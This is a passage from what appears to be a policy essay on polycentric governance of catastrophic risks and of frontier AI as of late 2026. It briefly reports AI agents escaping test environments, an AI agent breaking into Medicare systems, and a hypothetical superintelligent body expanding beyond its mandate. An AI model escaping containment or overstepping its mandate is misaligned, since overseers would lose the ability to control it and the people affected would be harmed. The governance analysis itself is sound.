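| Advise people to wear masks and get tested | The ministry withdraws the advice | Any health ministry, at home |
| Isolate a city | Residents can move again but do not recover their losses | The national health ministry, for a few days unless a court extends the order |
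| Release a vaccine that spreads by itself | Nobody can recall it | One body named in advance, after outside scientists have reviewed the plan |

Some of these categories are less clear than they look. A warning is usually harmless, but one that explains how to make the pathogen could do permanent damage, so alerts should describe symptoms and places and omit the method. Reversible steps also have drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues warn that agents who disagree may keep undoing each other's work, as when one ministry closes a border crossing and another tries to reopen it. A rule that the first precaution stands until an agreed review date would prevent this.

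Waiting can also have irreversible effects. If cases double every three days, they will quadruple while a named decider takes six days to reply. Each reserved decision therefore needs a deadline and a deputy who takes over when it passes. The rules must also state what happens if nobody replies. Silence could count as permission to isolate a small area, but it should count as a refusal when the decision is about the vaccine that spreads by itself.

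### Emergency powers that run out

Some emergencies require a center to do things it is not normally allowed to do, such as inspecting private laboratories without notice or taking over a factory. In the Roman Republic, one of the two consuls, who headed the government, met such needs by naming a dictator to serve for at most six months. The arrangement separated the person who declared the emergency from the one who received the power, and set an end date before anyone knew how the crisis would go.

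For the disease watch, the same approach might let the international health body declare an emergency that gives extra powers only to national ministries. The declaration would list those powers and the places where they apply. The powers would lapse after two weeks unless the members' courts renewed them, since a ministry that could renew its own powers would face no real limit. The first period should be about as long as independent laboratories need to confirm or reject the alarm, so that the courts have new evidence when they decide and the powers don't stay in place long after a false alarm.

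Technology could make some of these powers expire without anyone having to take them back. A ministry's access to private medical records could depend on a digital key that stops working after 14 days. An expiring key would not remove soldiers already in a laboratory, or stop a ministry from copying the records while the key worked. Sulla and Julius Caesar both held the Roman dictatorship beyond the usual six months because they commanded armies and nobody could make them leave.

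Governments are now considering emergency powers over AI itself. In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed letting state officials intervene in an AI company's work if they judge that its models may go rogue, according to ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026). His plan also includes "emergency brakes" to shut down dangerous models. Officials could reasonably order a pause of one model early, on weak evidence, because the order is fairly easy to reverse. If hospitals or other protective centers relied on that model, the order would be much harder to reverse, and they would need a replacement ready before the pause.

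### Alert channels that someone is watching

The easiest remedy may be to have a working channel in place before an emergency begins. Each center would have a named contact at every other center, and a sender who got no reply within an hour would call a second person. Regular drills would show whether the contacts still answer. With such an arrangement, OpenAI and Services Australia could have avoided the 36-hour delay when the email went unread, though not the four weeks before OpenAI sent it.

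Removing those weeks would require a rule that counts the reporting deadline from when a center first has good reason to suspect a problem. The center would send a short notice marked as unconfirmed, then add to it as it learned more. OpenAI's reporting framework, published in September 2026, provides for an initial notice as soon as possible when an incident affects another party. But Tom's Hardware reports that the company calls this route its "Slow Track", and aiming to publish a notice does not oblige it to tell the victim by a fixed date.

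After COVID-19, the panel proposed similar changes that would let the WHO send investigators quickly and publish information immediately, according to Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021). These powers would not let the WHO command a government, but they would make it harder for one government to delay a warning to the others.

Early notices would produce more false alarms, and people who receive too many stop paying attention. Centers could limit this by attaching a probability to each notice and publishing how often such estimates proved right. They should also never punish an honest mistake as heavily as a late report, or the company in the disease watch would go back to waiting until it was certain.

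### Whether AI buys time

AI could shorten the ten-day delay in the disease watch. Suppose it saves three days by ruling out the software fault and reading the alerts almost instantly, and saves the ministries one of their four days by preparing options. The response then begins after six days, when cases have grown fourfold instead of tenfold. Obtaining and testing the samples still takes three days, and ministers still need three more to settle who pays and who acts.

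If AI also helps an attacker design a pathogen whose cases double every day and a half, cases grow sixteenfold in six days. The defenders would be faster than before and still worse off. These numbers are again invented, but the asymmetry is real, because AI speeds up reading and analysis much more than it speeds up a laboratory culture or an argument between governments. The Medicare agent broke in between about 4 and 5 a.m., and the two organizations took about three months to find, report and confirm what it had done.

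*Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) argues that AI agents now act faster than people can oversee them. It warns that responding only with more automated controllers would gradually push people out of the decisions, and it calls for audits led by people. The essay offers no measurements, and a human-led audit afterward cannot stop an attack that lasts a few minutes. But its concern about pushing people out of decisions is sound for actions that nobody can undo.

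Speeding up one step can also cause problems at the next. Airlines, banks and a network at the US National Security Agency had outages in November 2026, and officials found no evidence that cyberattacks had caused them. Wall Street executives and the agency reportedly told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found had temporarily overwhelmed systems. ASPI attributes this to a newspaper report that cites three sources, so it is not well established. If it is correct, AI found the flaws faster than people could repair them safely.

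When a threat moves too fast for people to meet and discuss it, they would have to decide most of their response beforehand. Members of the disease watch could agree that an AI system may immediately send alerts and pause suspicious orders for synthetic DNA for up to 48 hours, but that a person must approve anything irreversible. They would also have to test these rules against deliberate abuse, since an attacker who learned what triggers a pause could trigger pauses repeatedly until the members switched the system off.

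## The record on global risks and on frontier AI

Most of the rules suggested so far for the disease watch have not been put into practice. But some polycentric systems have been running for decades, and researchers have tried to measure how well they perform. The most careful measurements come from American police departments.

### Police departments and hospitals

In 1970 Elinor Ostrom and her students at Indiana University began testing the reformers' claim that larger departments police better. They compared three suburbs near Indianapolis that had small police departments with adjoining neighborhoods that had similar residents but relied on the much larger city department. They asked people in both places whether they had been victims of crime, how quickly officers had come and how they rated the service. The small departments did as well as the large one, or better, on most questions.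 In a later study, two poor and mostly Black suburbs of Chicago received about the same service as similar neighborhoods inside the city, although Chicago spent many times as much on policing.

The group next studied St. Louis, then collected data on 80 metropolitan areas. Two departments rarely provided the same service to the same residents, although critics had expected wasteful duplication. Ostrom reported in her Nobel lecture that the most efficient departments got more out of their resources in areas with many departments than in areas with few. But areas were more efficient when a few producers handled radio communication and crime laboratories for everyone.

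These studies compared results, which few studies of polycentric governance do. But patrol work suits small units, and a patrol officer's mistake in one suburb does not endanger the next. Some departments can also be terrible even when the average is good. Ferguson, Missouri, in the same St. Louis area, has its own small police department. In 2015 the US Justice Department found that the city had pushed its officers to raise revenue through fines and that they routinely violated residents' rights, especially those of Black residents. Being small and local had not made the department answerable to residents. It took a federal agency with overlapping authority to expose the abuse, and the agency did so only after a police shooting had drawn national attention.

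American health care has even more kinds of centers, including hospitals, insurers, employers and several levels of government, and it performs much worse. McGinnis (2015) describes it as a deeply flawed "proto-polycentric" system, with overlapping authorities but too little coordination to count as fully polycentric. He finds that it lacks, among other things, electronic medical records that care organizations can exchange. Without them, a hospital may repeat a test because it cannot access another hospital's result. The country spends a larger share of its income on health care than any other rich country, yet its people die younger. Poor coordination is only part of the reason, since drug overdoses, guns and poverty also shorten lives.

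McGinnis, in *Commons, Institutional Diversity, and Polycentric Governance in US Health Policy*, is optimistic about the American health system because doctors, insurers, officials and community leaders keep inventing new treatments, ways to reduce errors and methods of payment. Germany also has dozens of competing health insurance funds, but national law determines most of what they must cover. Nearly everyone there has insurance, at a much lower cost per person than in the United States. One comparison can't prove that common rules make the difference, but it suggests that having many centers is not the main fault of the American system.

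In McGinnis's three stages, a system becomes fully polycentric only once its services run efficiently, so a system that performs badly can never count against the theory. Aligica and Tarko's three components (many centers, a single system of rules and an emergent order) are a fairer basis for judging polycentric governance by its results, because a system can have all three and still perform badly.

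### Climate policy from many directions

In 2009, shortly before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, Elinor Ostrom argued that waiting for a global treaty was a mistake. Cities, companies and regions could start cutting emissions immediately, and often had their own reasons to do so, such as lower fuel bills and cleaner air. If they tried different policies, everyone could learn which ones worked. She also warned that factories might move to places without emissions limits, certifiers might approve cuts that never happened, and some participants would leave the work to others.

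Nine years later the political scientists Andrew Jordan, Dave Huitema, Harro van Asselt and Johanna Forster edited *Governing Climate Change*, a book that turned such ideas into five propositions that researchers could test. Roughly, these hold that:

- climate initiatives tend to start locally, through self-organization;
- the centers adjust to one another without orders from above;
- having many centers encourages experiments;
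- trust builds up more easily in such a system;
- local initiatives work best under overarching rules that set goals and settle conflicts.

The contributors found a lot of experimentation. They also found that centers adjusted to one another by competing and trying to replace each other, as well as by collaborating and learning. Kellner, Petrovics and Huitema (2024), in *Polycentric Climate Governance*, judge that later studies have rarely confirmed the propositions.

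Kellner and colleagues searched for studies published between 2015 and May 2023 and found 86 articles. They kept those that had some empirical content, treated polycentric governance in depth and dealt with cutting emissions rather than adapting to climate change. They then dropped three more that were not relevant to their questions, leaving 28. Seven covered a single country, eleven covered several countries or cross-border networks, and none covered the whole world. Most were case studies based on interviews, documents and observation. Researchers can use these methods to learn how a network persuades a mayor to adopt a climate plan, but not to measure the resulting reduction in global carbon dioxide emissions.

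The review includes findings on the role of the state, the spread of local action and the use of power, but no measured cut in emissions caused by polycentric governance. Kellner and colleagues considered examining performance but chose other topics. So there is no good basis yet for saying that polycentric governance has reduced emissions. Global emissions have risen since 2009, but this doesn't settle the question either, because nobody knows how much they would have risen without it.

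Attribution would be difficult even with better data. Suppose a city joins a climate network and its emissions fall by 20 percent in ten years, while those of similar cities outside the network fall by 17 percent because the national power grid has become cleaner. The network can claim credit for at most three percentage points of the reduction, and less if the cities that joined were already more committed to cutting emissions. If the city and the national government both count the same cuts, adding their figures overstates the total reduction.

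The review is more informative about what local initiatives depend on. In several of the studies, national governments set the targets, paid for projects and penalized those who did not comply. Tuhkanen and Vulturius found that where governments failed to act, companies could pass off harmful business as green. Fisher and Leifeld found that more centers can also mean more places to stop a policy. Even the climate initiatives that people cite as examples of self-organization relied heavily on states, which counts against a defense of humanity made up only of volunteers.

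Formal independence can also hide a concentration of power. Kaiser found that transnational climate initiatives are headquartered mainly in North America and Europe, and that this has not changed as their number has grown. C40, a network of large cities, works with foundations and international organizations that favor market-based and technical solutions, which according to Leal and Paterson limits the members' ability to devise their own strategies. Researchers also know little about how polycentric systems use feedback to correct themselves over time, although in polycentric theory this ability to learn is one of their main advantages. Baldwin and colleagues (2023) identified this gap in *Empirical Research on Polycentric Governance*, and Kellner and colleagues think it is still open.

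### The ozone layer and asteroids

Governments have done much better at protecting the ozone layer. Cutting the chemicals that destroy it is a summation problem, like cutting greenhouse gases, but here governments created a central treaty with penalties. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and they have phased out almost all production of the chemicals it originally covered. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific panel projected that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

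The treaty's limits on trade with non-members gave countries a reason to join, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. The problem was also easier to solve than climate change because few companies made the chemicals, and some of them could sell the substitutes. A strict treaty might not have worked as well for fossil fuels, which supply most of the world's energy.

The other centers still operate alongside the treaty. Each government licenses and inspects its own companies, and scientists outside the treaty's secretariat measure the air. In 2018 American government scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that members had agreed to stop producing by 2010, were rising. Another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities then acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. This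 is close to what polycentric theorists hope for. Several groups watched the same problem, one noticed a violation, others located it, and a national government stopped it under a rule it had already accepted. But a secret copy of an AI model leaves no trace comparable to CFC-11, which stays in the air for decades and which anyone with the right instruments can measure.

The ozone treaty also encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, as Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) recount in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*. The treaty was thus undermining another environmental agreement, and no authority could order that the two be reconciled. Members did not agree to cut hydrofluorocarbons until the Kigali Amendment, nearly three decades after the treaty was signed.

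For asteroids, governments have built something like the detection stage of the disease watch. In 2013, a meteor injured over a thousand people around the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. That year, the UN endorsed a warning network that links observatories and space agencies, and a separate group in which the agencies plan how to deflect an asteroid. The warning network had a real test in December 2024, when a telescope in Chile found an asteroid about 60 meters wide that might hit the Earth in 2032. Teams at NASA and the European Space Agency each calculated its path from shared observations, and the network notified governments once the chance of an impact passed 1 percent. The estimate rose to about 3 percent in February 2025, then fell almost to zero within days as astronomers made more observations.

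The network issued an early warning with a stated probability of impact, then publicly lowered that probability, without any obvious loss of trust. This was easier than it would be with a pathogen, because asteroids are in plain view and nobody profits from concealing one. The network depends heavily on the United States, which pays for most of the searching. NASA alone carried out the first deflection test in 2022, crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortening the asteroid's orbital period by about half an hour. Governments have not agreed who would decide on a real deflection, or who would be responsible if it moved the point of impact from one country to another.

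In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2020), Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes found clusters of treaties and agencies for nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, and chemical and biological weapons, although they often doubted how effective these were. They found very little for supervolcanic eruptions, attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, or catastrophic uses of AI. The existing treaties differ greatly in strength. The chemical weapons treaty has inspectors who visit declared sites, while the biological weapons treaty has none. Hundreds of independent governments and agencies have existed for decades without dividing the dangers among themselves so that each one is dealt with.

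### Who governs frontier AI at the end of 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which a few companies build. Since 2020, governments have begun to fill the gap that Kemp and Rhodes described, and the European Union has gone furthest. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

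For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. If the company thought it had a one-in-four chance of paying it, the expected fine would be €300 million. As with fines for stealing water, this would deter only violations worth less than that to the company. Restricting the company's access to the European market could cost it far more.

The Commission has started by asking questions, and investigations may follow. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on August 24, titled "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On November 6 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about incidents where their AI agents had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had no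 overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

The reporting duty therefore exists and companies have reported under it, which is not true of most proposals for AI governance. But a regulator that learns of incidents from newspapers still depends on the party that caused the problem, as the Australian officials did in the Medicare case.

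The United States has no comparable federal law. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a similar law in New York takes effect on January 1, 2027. Virkkunen said several states were also investigating. In September, the Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce the accord.

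On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its two most advanced models for everyone who was not an American national, only days after their release, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The suspension was brief, but it confirmed European worries about dependence on American AI, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, which notes that the two models can find and fix software vulnerabilities. A European hospital or bank that used such a model to defend its systems could lose it overnight because of a decision in which its own government had no part. The Fund proposes a transatlantic forum to deal with such conflicts.

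The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" where the Chinese one refers to AI. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defines an incident and who is at each end of the channel. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that if one country's AI agents accidentally got into the other's infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

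Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on November 19. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said they agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. China's official news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a new position for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China win the race. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

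A third initiative came from smaller countries. On September 21 the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 leaders had signed by that day. It calls on companies to let independent evaluators test their models before release, and on governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

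The call is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at its launch. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reports that a year earlier, more than 200 prominent people, including senior staff of the leading AI companies, had urged governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The later call is a request to explore an institution, which is slow progress given that deadline.

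Several governments have also set up AI safety or security institutes, which test models, study risks and develop common methods. The institutes have technical skill that most regulators lack, but they can examine a model before release only if its developer agrees or a law gives them access.

### Polycentric or only fragmented

Judged by the three components, frontier AI clearly has enough independent centers, but they are very unequal. The June order shows that one government can take a protective tool away from the others, and most of them have nothing comparable to withhold in return.

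What is missing is a single system of rules. Each arrangement covers a different group, and only some of them can penalize anyone.

| Arrangement | Whom it covers | What happens to those who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer models in the EU | Fines or restricted access to the market |
| California and New York laws | Large developers that operate there | Fines |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Nothing in law |
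| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Nothing so far |
| Finnish–Norwegian call | Governments whose leaders signed | Nothing |
| Safety institutes | Mostly developers that grant access | The institute cannot test the model |

No rule in the table applies to every company able to build a dangerous system. The rules in the first three rows do not cover a developer in China that sells nothing in Europe or America, or a military laboratory in any country, because the EU's law exempts military uses. China has its own AI regulations, but nobody has linked them to the European or American ones.

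A polycentric order has begun to emerge in places, and the best example is inside the EU. Since December 2, EU law has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the AI Office both enforce the ban, and that individuals can complain to either or go directly to court. A victim whose national authority does nothing can therefore still turn to the AI Office or the courts. This arrangement is polycentric, with several centers of authority under one rule, but it works because the EU already has shared courts and laws.

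Cihon and colleagues suggest three tests for a group of institutions trying to govern AI: whether their rules conflict, whether they coordinate, and whether together they fill gaps without anyone ordering them to. On conflict, the June order cut European customers off from models they were using. Coordination has begun, but it consists mostly of plans to talk. The third test gives the clearest result. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues found that no international law clearly covered AI in cyberwarfare or AI that outperforms people at every task. Six years later, the closest thing to such a law is what Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in Shenzhen, and neither government has published a binding text.

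Global governance of frontier AI is fragmented, with a few polycentric parts. It has moved some way toward the "proto-polycentric" stage, since governments now at least react to the same incidents. The most important change would be a common duty to report serious incidents, with one definition that the United States, China and the EU all treat as binding. This rule would be modest, but it would be the first to apply to nearly all frontier AI companies.

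### A central institution or a network

The proposed international institution has revived an older dispute over whether to centralize governance. Cihon and colleagues examined this question for AI by studying trade, environmental and labor agreements, and found reasons for and against centralization.

Two of these considerations favor a central body. The first is political power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has made its rules the basis of international trade, and negotiators of environmental treaties have even avoided trade restrictions for fear of clashing with it. The second is cost, since a small country can send experts to one organization more easily than to ten, and ten organizations would compete for the same scarce specialists.

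Two other considerations count against central institutions. They are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 percent. A later round began in 1986, and its 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. If governments started negotiating an AI treaty in September 2026 and took as long as the later round, they would finish in April 2034. A central institution may also be brittle once built, because it is hard to change and its failure would discredit later attempts.

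The other drawback is that negotiators usually have to choose between wide membership and strict rules. The Paris climate agreement of 2015 has few legal obligations partly because negotiators wanted the United States to be able to join without a Senate vote. For emissions, a strict agreement with few members can be the better choice. If countries with 30 percent of the world's emissions halve theirs, the total falls by 15 percent, while a 10 percent cut by countries with 95 percent lowers it by only 9.5 percent. The calculation is different for a weakest-link problem. If five companies can build a dangerous system, an agreement that strictly controls four of them gives no protection from the fifth.

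The remaining two considerations could favor either one central body or several forums. Where there are several forums, governments can take an issue to whichever one suits them. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and finally to the WTO, over the protests of poorer ones, but campaigners against landmines also got their treaty by leaving a stalled forum. Coordination can come from a central body or develop gradually among separate institutions. The WTO grew out of many separate trade agreements, though this took decades.

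Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could do good, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. For now, they recommend watching whether the existing institutions organize themselves. They also observe that a decentralized system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. This offers less protection for AI if every safety institute depends on the same few companies for access to models, because those companies can withhold access from all the institutes at once.

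In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) responds to the Finnish–Norwegian call, which had the support of more than 30 countries by October. He considers its demands for testing and common standards essential but has doubts about the new institution. No single body runs the internet. One organization develops technical standards, another coordinates domain names, and regional registries hand out the numbers that identify devices. After the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, many separate teams formed to respond to such incidents. In 1990 they created a forum to warn and help one another.

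He wants the same for AI, with evaluation centers in many countries that use common methods, share incident reports and earn accreditation to handle sensitive models. A researcher in Nairobi might notice risks involving local languages or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. Having many centers would also produce more behavioral diversity than one world laboratory could.

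Komaitis admits that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was, but when comparing the two he does not discuss their different incentives for following standards. A network has to follow the internet's technical standards to connect to the others, whereas an AI developer that ignores a safety standard faces no automatic penalty and may reach the market sooner. The incident-response teams are a better precedent than the standards, but they help people who want help and have no power to inspect a company that refuses.

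The two sides are closer than the word "overseer" suggests. Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency inspects nuclear sites, but it cannot punish a state and has to report violations to its members and the UN Security Council. A similar body for AI could be part of a polycentric order. It would check what no single country can credibly check about its rivals, while national institutes would do most of the testing and governments would keep the power to impose penalties. The ozone treaty combined common rules with many independent observers in much the same way, and it has the best results of the global cases.

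It also relied on trade restrictions, which governments adopted before the WTO existed. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to make sure that fear of violating trade law did not keep them from using such restrictions.

Neither a network nor a central institution will achieve much if the leading powers stay out. Cihon and colleagues warn that the real problem may be geopolitical, in which case a new body would only add complexity. They note that states with a technological lead have mostly opposed bans on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in *The Straits Times*, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But he also thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead leaves him freer to talk. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that Brussels hopes for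 a global deal now that the American midterm elections are over.

Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison. This would leave out developers beyond the reach of both, but governments could do it while negotiating a treaty. Sweden and the United States, for example, restricted ozone-destroying chemicals in spray cans in the late 1970s, about a decade before the Montreal Protocol.

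## How the arrangement could turn into one ruler, capture or deadlock

Even if governments agreed on common rules for frontier AI and several independent centers enforced them, the arrangement would have to last as long as the dangers do. The successful commons Elinor Ostrom studied had lasted at least a century, but she chose them because they had survived, so they cannot be used to estimate how often similar institutions decay.

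Michael McGinnis, Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel have studied how polycentric governance can decay from within. They start with a tendency that looks harmless and follow it through many rounds of decisions. Each round slightly changes who has influence in the next, and the changes may accumulate until people are stuck in a situation that none of them chose. They call such an outcome a syndrome. According to the Ostrom Workshop's *Understanding undesirable trajectories of collective action*, a short summary from the research center at Indiana University, a polycentric system may:

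- make gross inequalities of power permanent;
- let private interests turn public authority to their own purposes;
- become authoritarian;
- become technocratic, so that experts rule;
- let powerful actors hide their intentions behind administrative burdens, which make complex programs even harder to understand.

A sixth possible failure is deadlock, in which so many centers can block a decision that hardly anything passes. The method identifies possible failures but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Baldwin, McGinnis and colleagues have proposed a framework to help researchers find out by tracing how a system's results affect its later decisions.

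For a defense of humanity, the most serious of the six are deadlock, authoritarian rule and technocratic rule.

### Deadlock from too many vetoes

Suppose the disease watch starts with three bodies that must all approve any change to its detection rules. The members later give a veto to a data protection board after a privacy scandal, and to a panel of affected countries after a false alarm ruins a tourist season. Each addition is reasonable but makes the rules a little harder to change.

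Suppose the bodies vote independently once a year, and each has a 0.9 chance of approving a change that the watch needs.

| Bodies that must approve | Chance of approval in one vote | Average number of yearly votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 8.2 |

Members can't easily end a deadlock caused by vetoes, because removing a veto usually requires the consent of whoever holds it. In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could end a session of parliament and void everything it had passed. Foreign powers paid deputies to do so, which kept the state weak. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791, but Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country. Poland's position between three powerful neighbors also contributed to its fall, but the case shows how outsiders can exploit a veto meant to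 protect against tyranny.

The watch could let every new veto expire after five years unless the members renewed it. But a minority that relies on its veto for protection would then lose it whenever the majority no longer supported it. As a compromise, the watch could limit each veto to the matter that justified it, so that the data protection board could block a rule about medical records but not one about wastewater.

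### One center takes over the others' work

Deadlock gives members a reason to hand a task to whichever center can get it done. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes three ways a hypothetical superintelligent AI system placed above human governments could expand beyond a limited mandate. Any center that performs better than the rest could expand in the same ways.

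In the disease watch, national parliaments might notice that the international health body's AI system finds outbreaks sooner than their own agencies do, and vote to let it take over detection. The agencies would then decline even though every vote was democratic. The body might also order a quarantine during a severe epidemic without the authority to do so, and the members might approve it afterward because it worked. If the limits of its mandate were unclear, the body could argue that the mandate already covers food, travel and farming, since disease spreads through all of them. If each such step moved 5 percent of the other centers' remaining powers to the health body, 14 steps would move about half.

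Rost proposes a different remedy for each route: constitutional limits that ordinary votes can't change, crisis rules agreed beforehand (such as emergency powers that expire), and an independent body to decide where a mandate ends.

The European Union has a milder safeguard. National parliaments can object that a proposed EU law deals with something member states should decide for themselves. If parliaments with at least a third of the votes object within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the proposal, but it may then keep it unchanged. Parliaments first reached this threshold in 2012, when twelve of them objected to a proposal on the right to collective action. The Commission did not accept their objections, and said it withdrew the proposal because governments did not support it. If members had been afraid to offend the Commission, or if its results had been better than everyone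 else's, it would have had little reason to give way.

There is a good case for giving the work to whichever center does it best, since refusing could lead to deaths. Rost replies that communities may reasonably value governing themselves even when someone else would do it better. That argument is more convincing for schools than for pandemics. For a defense against catastrophe, the better reply is that if one center does all the tasks, nobody else will have the skill to notice its mistakes.

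### Expert rule that nobody can check

Power can also shift to experts while every center keeps its formal authority. If a monitoring system works well for years, governments will be tempted to cut the staff who inspect it. The remaining inspectors would then find nothing even if something were wrong, and governments would cite their clean reports to justify further cuts.

Expert rule doesn't have to end this way. Most democracies leave interest rates to a central bank, but anyone can look up the inflation rate, legislators can question the bank's leaders with help from their own economists, and politicians can replace those leaders when their terms end. Rost observes that these checks work separately. A bank that explains itself badly still has to answer questions, and its leaders can still lose their jobs.

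No regular measure like the inflation rate can show how well a system guards against rare catastrophes, because ten years without an attack may mean only that nobody attacked. Checks on the system would have to rely much more on inspection, which suppliers may resist. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its developer treated the formula as a trade secret. The court allowed judges to keep using the scores, with a written warning about their limits, as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. Later research found that the program predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information.

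COMPAS was a simple statistical program, but judges could not check it because its workings were secret. A polycentric defense could avoid that problem by excluding every system whose supplier refuses to let inspectors examine it. The court's other idea, that a program may advise but not decide, depends on judges being able to reach their own conclusions.

### Centers that are equal only on paper

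One country, one vote is a rule about formal authority. Morrison, Adger and colleagues (2019), in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance*, argue that researchers have mostly studied this kind of authority and neglected less visible forms of power. They distinguish three forms. Power by design, such as a government's right to make laws, comes from written rules. Pragmatic power belongs to the people who carry out the rules and can interpret, delay or quietly ignore them. Framing power is the ability to influence what others think the problem is.

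Their examples show how the last two can defeat the first. An EU law commits member states to restoring their rivers and lakes through a plan for each river basin. Local officials close to farming interests used their discretion to weaken the standards. Farm groups portrayed the law as meddling by remote bureaucrats in Brussels, and kept the discussion on water quality and away from access and supply. In REDD+, a UN scheme that rewards developing countries for protecting forests, governments, local elites and foreign carbon traders got around the safeguards for indigenous communities and captured the benefits. But some local organizations used the same scheme to win more secure land rights for indigenous groups, so informal power can also help weaker groups.

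Morrison and colleagues warn that having many centers can hide such manipulation, because outsiders struggle to tell who is responsible for what. A system may then drift, keeping its old rules while the danger changes, or it may convert to goals that its founders never agreed to. Their cases come from environmental policy and illustrate the three forms of power, so they do not show how often this happens. In all three systems they examined, a government or international body had authority over the others and could have intervened, but a worldwide defense would usually have no such body.

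In the disease watch, laboratory staff who choose which samples to test first would have pragmatic power, and whoever defines an "unusual" illness would have framing power. If most members licensed their AI systems from one company, its engineers could have both kinds of power without a vote. Auditors should therefore examine who voted, who wrote the definitions, who set the software's defaults and whose alerts the laboratories tested first.

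### When one center pulls ahead

Human institutions usually gain on each other slowly. AI capabilities can grow exponentially, so a small difference in pace has large effects within a few years. Suppose five centers begin with equally capable AI systems. One center doubles its capability every six months, and the other four double theirs every eight. After t months, the leader's capability as a multiple of each rival's is

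2^(t/6) / 2^(t/8) = 2^(t/24)

so the multiple doubles every two years.

| Years | Leader's capability | Each rival's capability | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 33% |
| 4 | 256 | 64 | 50% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 512 | 67% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 4,096 | 80% |

If power were proportional to AI capability, the earlier limits on what a coalition can overpower would apply here. A coalition of every other center could overpower a leader with less than half of the total power, but a coalition with only half of the remaining power could overpower only a leader with less than a third. The leader in this example reaches a third after two years and half after four. Every center improves throughout, so the rivals might not feel they were falling behind.

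A lead in capability can also grow when centers improve at the same pace. If two centers both double their capability every six months and one is four months ahead, the leader is about 1.6 times as capable. If both speed up to one doubling a month and the lead is still four months, the leader is 16 times as capable.

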